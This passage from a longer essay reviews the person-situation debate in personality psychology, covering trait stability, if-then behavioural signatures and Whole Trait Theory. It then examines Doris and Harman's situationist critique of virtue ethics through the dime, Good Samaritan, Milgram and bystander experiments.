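Part of that evidence is a 2007 review by Brent Roberts and colleagues of studies that measured personality first and recorded outcomes later. Conscientiousness had a small correlation with living longer (.09), but it was larger than those for socioeconomic status (.02) and intelligence (.06). Divorce correlated .17 with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become distressed, and −.18 with agreeableness, compared with −.05 for socioeconomic status. Deniz Ones and colleagues estimated in 1993 that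 some kinds of tests correlate .41 on average with job performance, though this includes corrections for unreliable ratings and for the narrow range of people who get hired.

None of these figures can be used to predict how one person's life will go. In the binomial display, a correlation of .09 becomes 54.5% against 45.5%. A difference of that size could be useful to an insurer with a million customers, but of little use to a doctor with one patient. The correlations also don't show why the trait and the outcome go together. Conscientious people may live longer because they smoke less, or because whatever made them conscientious also made them healthy.

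Many older findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the studies, so Christopher Soto retested 78 published associations between life outcomes and the Big Five, the five broad traits that most researchers now use: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. He registered his plans in advance, used a median sample of 1,504 people, and published the results in 2019. He found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 87% of the attempts, which is a very good record for psychology, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. The project mainly confirms that the associations exist, though, because Soto relied largely on surveys in which people described both their traits and their lives, and did not follow them for decades to see whether the trait came first.

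### What averaging leaves out

Mischel never disputed that averages are more stable than single acts. He and Peake objected in 1982 that averaging across situations removes the variation that psychologists should explain. Suppose two pharmacists are late equally often over a year, but one is late only for friends and the other only for work. A manager who knew only their averages could not tell which of them to trust with the morning handover.

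Mischel and Peake also argued that averaging had improved the wrong kind of consistency, since the Carleton students' different conscientious behaviours remained almost unrelated. But they had averaged over repeated occasions, which cancels only the noise. Averaging over different kinds of situation also cancels what is peculiar to each situation. If two measures of conscientiousness correlate .13, the average of twenty such measures should correlate about .75 with the average of another twenty, so Epstein can cite a high correlation even though Mischel can cite a low one.

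Later work moved the dispute somewhat in Epstein's favour. Krahé reports that two reanalyses of the Carleton data, by James Conley and by Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson, found substantially more consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Ed Diener and Randy Larsen found in 1984 that the responses most stable over time also tended to be the most consistent across situations. But averaging cannot create consistency where there is none, since the formula gives zero when *r* is zero. When Debbie Moskowitz observed children for eight weeks, she could predict one kind of dominant behaviour better from an average of the others than from any single one, but dependent behaviour showed little coherence even after averaging. Researchers have to test each trait separately to find out whether the word for it describes a real tendency.

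Epstein answered Mischel and Peake in 1983, and his memoir repeats the gist of his position. He held that a researcher can average over repeated occasions of one situation, over a group of similar situations, or over a broad sample of someone's life, depending on the question. He had never recommended averaging over everything. To learn how the second pharmacist behaves at work, a researcher would average her behaviour at work. This is a sound reply to the charge that averaging must ignore situations, but it is also a partial concession, because the researcher must now know which situations belong together before averaging.

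Trait researchers also doubt that narrower descriptions are always better. Funder imagines a woman, Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home. At home, she leaves dinner to her husband but not decisions about money. Each refinement improves the prediction but explains less, and there is no obvious place to stop. We learn almost nothing from being told that Mary dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings. By contrast, if we infer from someone's many friends that she is extraverted, we can also predict that she likes loud music. Funder holds that this inference isn't circular because the new prediction could be wrong.

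Epstein thought that traits are most useful as descriptions and themselves need explaining, whether by biology, learning or the way people think. He also came to agree with Mischel that psychologists should find out in which circumstances someone is aggressive, not only whether she is more aggressive than average.

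## The interactionist view: stable patterns of variation

Epstein agreed that psychologists should find out in which circumstances someone is aggressive. This brought his position close to that of the interactionists, who claim that people's stable characteristics are often the ways their behaviour changes from one situation to another.

Suppose a school records how often two boys, Adam and Ben, are aggressive with weaker children and with adults. The numbers are invented.

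| | Aggressive with weaker children | Aggressive with adults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40% of encounters | 10% | 25% |
| Ben | 10% | 40% | 25% |

A researcher who averages over situations will give the boys the same score. One who ranks them in each situation will find that their order reverses, and may call them inconsistent. But if next month's figures are similar, a teacher who has seen both tables can predict which boy will hit a smaller child and which will shout at the headmaster. Mischel uses a similar pair to argue that averaging also discards clues to people's motives. Adam, for example, may enjoy having power over others, while Ben may resent others having power over him.

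Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda call such a pattern an if–then signature. In the notation used earlier, Adam and Ben have the same person part, *P*, but opposite person-by-situation parts, *PS*. Trait researchers who average over situations cancel *PS* along with the noise. This loses information only if real people's patterns recur.

### The summer camp

Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. They published the main results in 1994, and Mischel and Shoda built a theory on them in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995).

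Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. Even a stable habit of quarrelling at woodwork would tell us little about how a child behaves at home. Shoda and his colleagues wanted features that could occur anywhere and that mattered to the children. They asked children and staff to say everything they could about particular children, and noted the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations to cover the combinations: another child teased or threatened the child, another child approached in a friendly way, an adult praised the child, an adult warned the child, and an adult imposed "time out" from the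 group's activity.

Observers followed the children, aged 7 to 13, for six weeks and an average of 167 hours each. Nearly all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so this difference doesn't distinguish one child from another. The researchers therefore standardised each child's behaviour within each situation, which removes the situation part, *S*, and leaves *P*, *PS* and noise.

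They then divided the occasions of each situation into two sets, which gave every child two profiles of five scores, and correlated the two profiles. This correlation compares a single child's profiles across five situations, whereas those in earlier sections compare many people in two situations. Because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, a child's general aggressiveness does not raise it. If children differed only in their general level of aggression, the ups and downs left in each profile would be noise, and the correlations should average about zero.

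One boy, Child 9, was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult warned him, but below average when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at .89. Child 28 was most aggressive when other children were friendly to him and unremarkable when adults warned him. His profiles correlated at .49.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations only |
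|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | .19 | .20 |

All the averages over five situations were statistically significant, but the researchers could not calculate one for physical aggression because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after praise from an adult. Over the three unpleasant situations, the averages for whining and friendly talk were not significant.

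These averages roughly estimate V(*PS*) / [V(*PS*) + V(*E*)], the share of the remaining variation that recurs once we remove each child's general level. Nearly half of it recurred for verbal aggression but less than a fifth for friendly talk, so treating the variation in friendly talk as noise would not have been far wrong. Perhaps most strikingly, some children reliably responded more aggressively to an adult's warning than to time out, or the reverse, although both are punishments of a sort.

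The evidence comes from the averages, because a single child's correlation is based on only five points and has to exceed about .88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Child 28's signature could therefore be an accident. Stable profiles can also arise without any signatures. Scores are noisier in situations that seldom occur, and standardising them makes a generally aggressive child look consistently less exceptional in those situations. But this effect is small. If the repeatable share of the variance ranged from 30% to 80% across the five situations, it would produce an average stability of only about .04.

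A more serious limitation is that the children spent all six weeks of camp with the same peers and counsellors. Child 9 may have reacted badly to warnings in general, or to one counsellor who gave most of them, and data from one camp cannot distinguish these explanations. The children were also in treatment for aggression, so their patterns of aggression may be more distinct than those of most children.

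### Students who call themselves consistent

Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed in 1974 that researchers find so little consistency because they include people to whom the trait does not apply. They predicted, for instance, that people who see themselves as consistently conscientious would behave that way across situations. Mischel and Peake's study of Carleton students, described earlier, did not support this prediction.

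Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data on these 63 students and calculated the stability of each student's profile. It averaged nearly .5 among students who considered themselves consistent and was negligible among the rest. Mischel concluded that people's sense of their own consistency is not an illusion. On this account, a student who always attends class and never tidies her room may call herself consistent because she recognises that pattern.

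This neat result mostly restates an earlier finding in terms of patterns. Mischel and Peake had already found that the students who called themselves consistent were more stable over time within each kind of situation. If two groups are equally inconsistent across situations and one is more stable within them, that group will almost inevitably have more stable profiles too. The reanalysis also cannot show whether students notice the pattern or only notice that they do the same thing in the library every week.

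The camp data offer some independent support. Observers judged how well each child fitted descriptions such as "the friendly child" or "the aggressive child", and their judgements depended on how the child's behaviour varied across situations as well as on its average level. People seem to use if–then information when they have it, even if they then describe someone with a single adjective.

### How a situation leads to an act

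To explain where signatures come from, Mischel and Shoda proposed the cognitive-affective personality system, usually shortened to CAPS (Mischel later preferred "processing" to "personality"). It is a network of mental units of five kinds:

- encodings, or the categories a person uses for herself, other people and events;
- expectancies and beliefs, including beliefs about what she is able to do;
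- feelings, including bodily reactions;
- goals and values;
- competencies and plans for carrying out and controlling her actions.

A feature of the situation activates some units, which activate or inhibit others, and this eventually leads the person to act. Mischel and Shoda's example is someone waiting for the results of a medical test. She encodes features of the situation as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, and the anxiety makes her look for more signs of danger, which strengthens her sense of threat. She comes to believe she can do nothing about it, expects the worst, and falls back on whatever defensive habits she has. Another patient might have no strong link between the threat and the belief that it is uncontrollable, and might start writing down questions for the doctor.

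People differ in how easily particular units become active and in how the units are connected. According to the theory, the connections stay much the same across situations unless learning, development or a biochemical change alters them, but the pattern of activity changes all the time. Behaviour can therefore vary a great deal without any change in the underlying personality.

Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 imaginary people whose networks differed, and exposed each to 15 situations. The average stability of their profiles was .66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above .20. The simulated people also differed in their average level of behaviour, although no unit in any network stood for a general tendency. Stable averages like those Epstein found therefore do not require a broad trait inside the person, and may just be what a network produces over many situations.

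The simulation can only show that such a system is possible. Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that the size of the stability coefficients depends on how much unpredictability the programmer builds in. They also chose the connections in their network diagram arbitrarily, to illustrate the idea. A network of just ten units has 90 possible one-way connections, while a profile from the camp has five scores, so somebody could find a network to match any profile. If a person departs from her pattern, a defender of the theory can say that her internal state was different that day, or that she saw it as a different type of situation.

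Mischel has described CAPS as a "meta-theory", a framework within which others can build specific theories. This is a fair answer to the charge that CAPS fits anything, but it means the evidence has to come from those specific theories. One example comes from Geraldine Downey and Scott Feldman's work on rejection sensitivity, which studied people who readily expect rejection, often after a history of family violence. In the proposed network, a partner's attention to someone else triggers the thought "she doesn't love me", which leads to anger and attempts at control. The network should make such people more hostile than others when a partner seems uncaring, and unusually attentive when they are courting someone new or about to lose a partner. Because the theory specifies both halves of this signature in advance, evidence could show it to be wrong.

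Experiments can also test the claim that people's responses to a situation depend on how they encode it. In Mischel's studies of four-year-olds waiting for a treat, children who thought about the salty crunch of pretzels found it very hard to wait, while those who thought of the same pretzels as little logs waited easily. This is evidence that encoding affects action, but it does not show that each child has a stable network of her own.

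### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson combines variation with stability in a different way, by treating a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary behaviour, with a centre and a spread. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* (2001) reported three studies, each lasting two to three weeks. Participants carried handheld devices and, several times a day, rated what they were doing on scales from 1 to 7 for each of the Big Five traits.

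*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that the typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. One person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from one another. It varied about as much as emotions do. But when Fleeson compared participants' averages for one week with their averages for another, the correlations were typically around .9.

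People's behaviour can vary widely from moment to moment while their averages stay stable. Suppose that each person's extraversion varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that these averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 points across people. Single ratings taken at two moments will correlate about .26. But if people are rated five times a day, their averages for one week will correlate about .93 with their averages for another. If one person's average is 0.6 points above the group's and another's is 0.6 points below, the second person will still be the more extraverted in about a fifth of randomly paired moments.

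This largely repeats Epstein's point about averaging. Fleeson adds that the spread is also a characteristic of the person, since some people reliably vary more than others. For extraversion, this partly reflects how strongly they react to cues in the situation. Diener and Larsen had found a related pattern in their 1984 study, which sampled 3,512 occasions from the lives of 42 people. People who were consistent between two particular situations were more likely than others to be consistent between different ones too.

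Fleeson's early studies relied on people's ratings of themselves, so the stable averages might have reflected a stable self-image. He later brought 97 people into the laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each and had observers rate them. Most of the variation was still within people, and the features of their distributions were again stable, with correlations of about .80. The setting was controlled, so participants could not have produced this stability by arranging their lives to suit themselves. However, laboratory sessions provide less evidence about whether the same people would keep their positions relative to one another at home and at work.

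In 2015 Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed this into Whole Trait Theory. Its descriptive part is the distribution, and its explanatory part is the goals, beliefs and interpretations that produce each momentary state. A shy student may talk to everyone at a party because she wants to make friends in a new city, and say nothing in a seminar because she expects to be wrong. If she has such goals and expectations more or less often than other people, her average will differ from theirs. The explanatory part resembles CAPS and has the same weakness, since inner processes are hard to measure and a researcher can often think of a suitable goal afterwards. The theories differ mainly in that Fleeson keeps broad traits as useful summaries of how people act, whereas Mischel prefers to start from the if–then pattern.

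### Predicting one person at a time

A good way to find out whether a personal pattern is real is to use it to predict what that person does next. *Modeling the mind* describes a method of measuring signatures that lends itself to this. The researcher observes one person many times and fits a regression, an equation that estimates how much her behaviour changes when a given feature of the situation is present. For Adam, the equation would be

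chance of aggression = 10% + 30% × (1 if the other person is a weaker child, 0 if an adult)

For Ben, it would be 40% − 30% × the same term. The coefficients, +30 and −30, are the boys' signatures, and they could turn out to be wrong next month.

Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, built separate models for 104 students at Washington University in St. Louis. The students reported their feelings, behaviour and surroundings an average of about 57 times each. The models used each report to predict whether the student's next one, roughly four hours later, would mention loneliness, procrastination or studying in the past hour. Beck and Jackson trained each model on the first three-quarters of a student's reports and tested it on the rest. The separate test was essential because, with up to 68 predictors and only about 43 training reports per student,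 a model could easily have fitted the training reports without being able to predict later ones.

The models were right 87% of the time on average for loneliness, 82 to 83% for procrastination and 77 to 79% for studying. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because if a student feels lonely in one report out of ten, a model that always predicts "not lonely" will be right 90% of the time. A fairer measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to an occasion when the student was lonely than to one when she was not. Guessing would give 50%. On this measure, the models averaged 70 to 76% for loneliness, 69 to 70% for procrastination and 63 to 68% for studying. These averages are well above chance, but each student had only about fourteen test reports, so the figure for any one person is very uncertain.

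Beck and Jackson also compared models that used only psychological predictors, such as moods and momentary personality, only situational predictors, or both. They report that person and situation together predicted behaviour for most students, and that the important predictors differed greatly between students. An interactionist would expect those differences. How well person and situation together predicted behaviour depends on the method and the measure of success, as the figures for procrastination show. AUC is the fairer measure just described. Elastic net is a form of regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors, and a random forest combines many decision trees.

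| Method and measure | Best with both | Best with psychological only | Best with situational only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, accuracy | 69% of students | 24% | 7% |
| Elastic net, AUC | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| Random forest, accuracy | 44% | 17% | 38% |
| Random forest, AUC | 37% | 35% | 28% |

With so few test reports, much of this variation is probably due to chance, and it would be unwise to call any individual student a "situation person" based on it. The sample may also be unusually orderly, because Beck and Jackson had to drop 85 students who completed fewer than 40 surveys.

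Even the meaning of a trait may differ between people. When researchers compare many people, measures of the Big Five tend to form five groups of behaviours that go together. When they follow one person over time, Beck and Jackson note, the number of groups ranges from two to seven depending on the person, and the behaviours in each group also differ. For example, one person may become tidier whenever she becomes more sociable, while for another the two are unrelated.

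We know much less about how long such patterns last. Beck and Jackson (2020), in *Consistency and Change in Idiographic Personality*, point out that people's ranks on trait measures stay quite stable even over decades, but that it has been unclear how person-specific patterns develop. Nissen and Beck (2025) link features of a person's own network of behaviours to later change in that person's traits, and Lee and Beck (2026) model networks that change over time. Such models are more flexible than a fixed signature, so it is even more important to test them on occasions not used to fit them.

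### Whether "both matter" settles anything

Interactionists agree with situationists that a broad trait predicts a single act poorly and that the low correlations in behaviour across situations are real. They also agree with trait researchers that people differ in their average behaviour and that these averages are stable and useful. Mischel calls the stable average Type 1 consistency and the stable pattern of variation across situations Type 2 consistency, and says that a theory of personality must explain both. Fleeson thinks this agreement leaves nothing to debate.

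Saying that "both matter" settles very little if it means only that behaviour depends on people and on situations, because hardly anyone had denied that. Interactionists make a stronger claim, which Adam and Ben illustrate. The two boys are equally aggressive when averaged over situations, so the person part is zero. The situation part is also zero, because the two situations produce equal aggression when averaged over the boys. Yet we can predict a boy's behaviour far better if we know both who he is and whom he is dealing with than if we know only one of these. In such a case, it makes no sense to ask whether the person or the situation matters more.

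The evidence is mixed on how often real behaviour is like this. The camp study found a substantial recurring pattern for verbal aggression and very little for friendly talk. Beck and Jackson acknowledge that studies measuring people and situations together have tended to find that each has its own effect, with little interaction between them. This need not contradict the camp results, because those studies test whether, say, extraverts as a group respond differently to parties, and so miss patterns peculiar to individuals. But individual patterns take a long time to discover. Finding the signatures at the camp took an average of 167 hours of observation per child, while an employer choosing between two applicants will have perhaps one hour and a reference.

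The interactionist also has to say which situations count as the same. If Nadia applies for a job at another hospital, the manager there can roughly predict her punctuality from her average. Her behavioural signature allows a better prediction if she is punctual whenever other people depend on her, since people will depend on her there too. But if she is punctual only because one colleague at her present hospital makes a fuss when she is late, the signature could be a worse guide than the average. Years of handovers at her present hospital would fit either explanation, so the manager couldn't tell from them which is right.

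## Doris and Harman's argument against character

The manager who interviews Nadia only has to guess how often she will be on time, but a philosopher who calls someone honest or brave usually claims much more. Virtue ethics, an approach to morality descended from Aristotle, starts from the question of what sort of person to be, rather than from rules or results. Aristotle thought that a good person's character is firm and hard to change, and that even great misfortune will never make such a person do hateful or mean things. Around 2000, the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman argued that psychologists had already found evidence that hardly anyone is like this.

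Most psychologists had given up the stronger forms of situationism by then. But a trait strong enough to meet Epstein's standard may still be much weaker than Aristotle's account of character requires, so the compromise in psychology did not settle the philosophical question.

### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives a version of the argument that Christian Miller reconstructed. With its assumption about virtue written out, it goes roughly like this:

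1. A virtue such as compassion or honesty is a global trait, one that shows itself reliably across widely different situations.
2. If most people had such traits, well-designed studies would find most people acting accordingly across situations, including difficult ones.
3. Well-designed studies do not find this.
4. Therefore most people do not have the virtues.

The same reasoning applies to vices such as cruelty. Doris and Harman add that this is a problem for virtue ethics if it relies on people having such traits.

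Doris calls global traits "robust". In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book, he ties each trait to a prediction that someone who has it will show the relevant behaviour, in situations that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. He admits that "markedly" is vague. How consistent a person must be also depends on the virtue. In *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, Alfano (2013) distinguishes low-fidelity virtues such as generosity, which allow many lapses, from high-fidelity ones. Faithfulness is a high-fidelity virtue, since a husband who turns down 80% of his chances to cheat on his wife is not faithful.

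Doris also wants at least some of the evidence to come from situations that make the behaviour difficult. If everyone at a party is chatting, we learn little about Omar from seeing him chat too. This is one reason Doris thinks Epstein's averages cannot rescue virtue. The other is that averages predict single acts poorly, as the calculation for Newcomb's campers showed. A camp director can manage with averages, but calling a ship's officer brave implies a prediction about what he will do when a particular ship starts to sink.

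Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, defends three theses:

- Differences in behaviour across a population owe more to differences between situations than to differences between people's dispositions.
- The evidence counts against robust traits. Someone who seems to have a trait will often act against it when the situation changes.
- A person's dispositions are often a moral mixture, with good ones for some situations and bad ones for others.

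The first two theses are easy to confuse. Almost everybody tries to escape severe pain, so that disposition is robust but does not distinguish one person from another. Conversely, someone in very unusual circumstances may behave unlike everyone else without having any robust trait.

Doris accepts that people have lasting dispositions. He thinks they have many local traits, each stable over time but tied to a narrow type of situation. His deliberately comic example is being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". He calls a personality made up of such traits fragmented. One of his examples is Eduard Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jews after the Nazis had made it illegal and later became a war criminal at Auschwitz.

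A fragmented personality resembles an if–then signature, and Doris cites the summer-camp research to support local traits. But Mischel and Shoda expect one network of beliefs and goals to explain why a person has a particular pattern, while Doris expects no such unity, at least not a moral one.

### Harman's stronger claim

Doris accepts that a few people may be truly virtuous or vicious. Harman went further, writing in 1999 that "it may even be the case that there is no such thing as character", and he recommended giving up talk of character and virtue. Kupperman, in *Indispensability of character* (2001), quotes him as claiming, with a qualification, that people of different characters will do pretty much the same thing in exactly the same situation, apart from random variation.

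Harman mainly questions our reason for believing in character, which is that we seem to see it in the people we know. If the fundamental attribution error leads us to see traits whether or not they are there, seeing them is no evidence that they exist. In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), Harman compares us to psychotherapists who trust their method because of their own experience with patients. He also dismisses personality psychology because, he says, it studies people's ideas about character rather than character itself.

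The dismissal is unfair to the field. Fleeson's laboratory observers found stable differences between people under controlled conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone does much the same thing apart from chance. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, adds that we have good reason to doubt that the errors psychologists induce in the laboratory are typical of how we judge people in ordinary life.

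By 2009, Harman no longer thought that social psychology demonstrates that there are no character traits. He held only that it should make us less confident that such traits obviously exist. This weaker claim is much easier to defend and is close to Doris's view.

### The dime in the phone booth

Doris and Harman concentrated on compassion because psychologists had run far more experiments on helping than on other moral behaviour. They could also cite the low correlations between children's acts of honesty. Doris opened his 1998 paper with an experiment that Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972. As callers left a phone booth in a shopping centre, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Some callers had found a dime that the researchers had planted in the coin return.

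| | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Found a dime | 14 | 2 |
| Found no dime | 1 | 24 |

If these numbers are right, knowing whether a stranger has just found ten cents is more useful for predicting whether she will help than knowing whether she takes in stray cats. The correlation between finding the dime and helping is about .85, roughly twice as large as those for the famous experiments in Funder and Ozer's comparison. But the study had only 41 participants, and the effect is enormous for such a small cause, so the result should be replicated.

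Blevins and Murphy in 1974 and Weyant and Clark in 1977 repeated the dime study and found no effect. Levin and Isen did find one in 1975, when the help was posting a letter that someone seemed to have left in the booth. The Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges the problems with repeating the dime study, but points out that many other studies have found effects of mood on helping. So good moods probably do make people somewhat more helpful. But the dime study was alarming because its effect was so large, and the table above is not a reasonable estimate of the effect's size.

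### The hurried seminarians

In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students training for the ministry at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then walk to another building to give it. They told some students that they had time to spare, some that they should go straight over, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late.

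The study had only 40 students, and the percentages correspond to 5 of 8 unhurried students and 1 of 10 late ones. With groups that small, the true helping rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90% for unhurried students and anywhere up to about 45% for late ones. Hurry probably reduced helping, but the study is too small to show by how much.

The small sample also undermines the best-known claim about the study, that the parable made no difference. Of the students about to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson could not rule out chance, but as Anthony Greenwald pointed out in 1975, that does not mean there was no effect.

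In a further study in 1978, Batson and other colleagues varied how much the researcher needed the participant to arrive. Hurry reduced helping mainly when the researcher was counting on the participant. Many of the late seminarians may therefore have walked on because they felt torn between two people who needed them, which is a much more ordinary failing than forgetting compassion because they were late.

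### Milgram's obedience studies

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version philosophers usually discuss, he was in the next room, where he demanded to be let out and later screamed in agony. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

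Milgram asked people who had not taken part in his experiment how far they would go. Their average answer was about 150 volts, and no one predicted going beyond 300. They thought that at most 1 or 2% of other people would continue to the maximum shock. Doris uses the gap between these predictions and what Milgram's subjects did to argue that confidence in character is dangerous, since people who are sure of their own decency will not be on their guard.

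Obedience also changed a great deal when Milgram changed the arrangements.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in the next room, voice audible | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer has to force the victim's hand onto a plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters contradict each other | 0% |

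The table fits Doris's first thesis well, but it is much less clear that the differences between the conditions are as trivial as finding a dime. Touching a screaming man, or seeing two others refuse, gives a person more reason to stop, or at least makes the reasons harder to ignore. A volunteer who stops when the experimenters disagree is responding to something relevant, because his only reason to continue was that the people in charge knew what they were doing.

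Ethical rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's study. Jerry Burger ran a partial one in 2009 and stopped all participants soon after 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demands to be released. In Milgram's study, 82.5% of participants were willing to go past that point, compared with 70% in Burger's. Most of those who went past it in Milgram's study continued to the end. The basic result has therefore held up over more than forty years.

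The meaning of Milgram's result is less certain. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Gina Perry and colleagues analysed an unpublished report by Milgram's assistant on whether the volunteers had believed the shocks were real. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. If some volunteers continued because they suspected a trick, 65% is too high an estimate of how many people would torture a stranger on request. But the volunteers reported their beliefs afterwards, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember being suspicious.

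Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher suggest that the volunteers went along because they believed in the scientific project, not because they blindly followed orders. In Burger's study, nobody continued after the experimenter said that they had no choice, which is difficult to explain if people simply obey commands. But Haslam and Reicher's interpretation does not show that the volunteers were compassionate.

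### Bystanders in the laboratory and on camera

In an experiment that Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin published in 1969, participants heard a crash in the next room, then a woman's scream and cries of pain. Of those who were alone, 70% went to help. When a stranger who was working for the researchers sat in the room and did nothing, only 7% helped. When two participants who did not know each other were in the room, someone helped in 40% of the pairs. If each had been as likely to help as a person alone, the figure would have been 91%.

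Richard Philpot and colleagues studied 219 surveillance-camera recordings of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and reported in 2019 that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. This does not refute the laboratory finding. The recordings showed about 16 bystanders on average, of whom fewer than 4 intervened, so any one bystander had only about a 23% chance of intervening. With that many onlookers, a victim will usually get help even if most of them do nothing. The recordings also don't show what the same people would have done alone.

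In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the bystander experiments, which had more than 7,700 participants in total. The average bystander effect was about a third of a standard deviation, equivalent to a correlation of about .17, and it was smaller in dangerous emergencies. The effect is real, but much smaller than a drop in helping from 70 to 7%.

### A plague on both houses

Philosophers on both sides have had to reconsider their evidence because of the replication crisis, in which many well-known findings in psychology did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Alfano had earlier sided with the sceptics about character, but in *A plague on both your houses* he argues that the critics relied on a biased sample of studies, and that their most troubling findings replicate worst.

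By "troubling" he means behaviour that virtue ethics cannot account for, such as someone acting coldly because a researcher has just exposed her to the idea of physical cold without her noticing. A person who keeps a wallet because she wants the money is not troubling in this sense, since virtue ethics has always allowed for temptation. If unnoticed influences like the researcher's caused much of our conduct, it would be doubtful whether people respond to reasons at all. Alfano argues that large replication projects such as Many Labs have removed most of the grounds for this worry.

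He overstates this a little. The first Many Labs project failed to reproduce two priming effects, but it did reproduce a classic framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the researcher describes the same outcomes as gains or losses. The projects also did not repeat Milgram's studies or the seminarian study. But their results weaken the impression that almost anything can sway people's behaviour.

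Alfano is harder on most defenders of virtue, who he says made their theories impossible to refute when they could have questioned the evidence. He compares them to theologians who look for God in whatever science has not yet explained. He complains that some treat experiments as irrelevant in principle but accept anecdotes about virtuous people. He also criticises defenders who take psychology seriously. Daniel Russell openly calls his theory of virtue unfalsifiable, Nancy Snow depends on priming research by John Bargh that has often failed to replicate, and Miller uses many studies from the 1970s and 1980s with as few as 20 people per group.

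In place of the old experiments, Alfano cites research by John Rauthmann and colleagues on eight features of situations, including whether there is a job to do, whether someone could be deceived and whether potential partners are present. He reports that these features account for 24 to 74% of the variance in behaviour, against 3 to 18% for broad traits. The comparison somewhat favours situations. If behaviour varies mostly within each person, as Fleeson found, a person's average cannot account for most of the variance, and a feature such as "social interaction is possible" will naturally predict talking. Alfano's main point, which does not depend on the percentages, is that all eight features give people reasons to act. People who respond to them may still act badly, but they act in a way that a virtue theorist can recognise.

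### Virtue may be rare

The most common reply to Doris and Harman is to accept their conclusion and deny that it matters. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment and have no idea what is truly fine. DePaul argues that the experiments came out almost exactly as Plato would have predicted. Virtue ethics describes what people should be like, so it could be correct even if very few people measure up to it.

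Doris grants that the experiments leave room for a few exemplary people, but he replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal. Its defenders had presented it as a realistic account of how people develop and why they act as they do, and Aristotle said that he was studying virtue in order to become good, not merely to know what virtue is. If almost nobody can come close to the ideal, defenders of the theory need other evidence that thinking about the ideal improves people's conduct more than thinking about duty or consequences does.

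Imitating an ideal person can even make things worse. Doris borrows an example about losing a game of squash. A perfectly reasonable player would shake the winner's hand. But a player who knows that he will hit the winner if he gets that close had better smile and leave. To act well, he needs accurate knowledge of his own weaknesses, and Doris thinks situationist research is a good source of it. (His advice to choose one's situations carefully follows from the same thought.)

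This is a good answer to anyone who recommends just copying saints. It is less effective against a virtue theorist who counts knowledge of one's own weaknesses as part of practical wisdom, as most Aristotelians readily could. There is also a little evidence that exemplary people exist. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for volunteering and 25 similar people without one. The winners were more committed to their communities and better at combining the community's interests with their own. But the interviews did not test how people behave. Alfano remarks that finding out whether somebody is really a saint would require systematically tempting and tormenting them, which no ethics committee would permit.

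### Virtue as judgement

Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas object that Doris and Harman attacked the wrong idea of character. A virtue in Aristotle's sense is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, not a habit of doing one kind of thing, such as picking up papers. It requires practical wisdom about what matters more in the circumstances. On Kamtekar's view, a virtuous person is consistent by the standard of her own values and goals, but may look inconsistent to someone who only counts how often she helps. Allport had made much the same complaint about the tests of honesty in schoolchildren.

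A related suggestion is that Milgram's volunteers may have been compassionate but gave too much weight to another good quality, such as keeping an agreement or trusting an expert. *Virtue, Virtue Skepticism, and the Milgram Studies* (2007) goes further, arguing that the obedience experiments support the view that some consistent traits exist, including some virtues.

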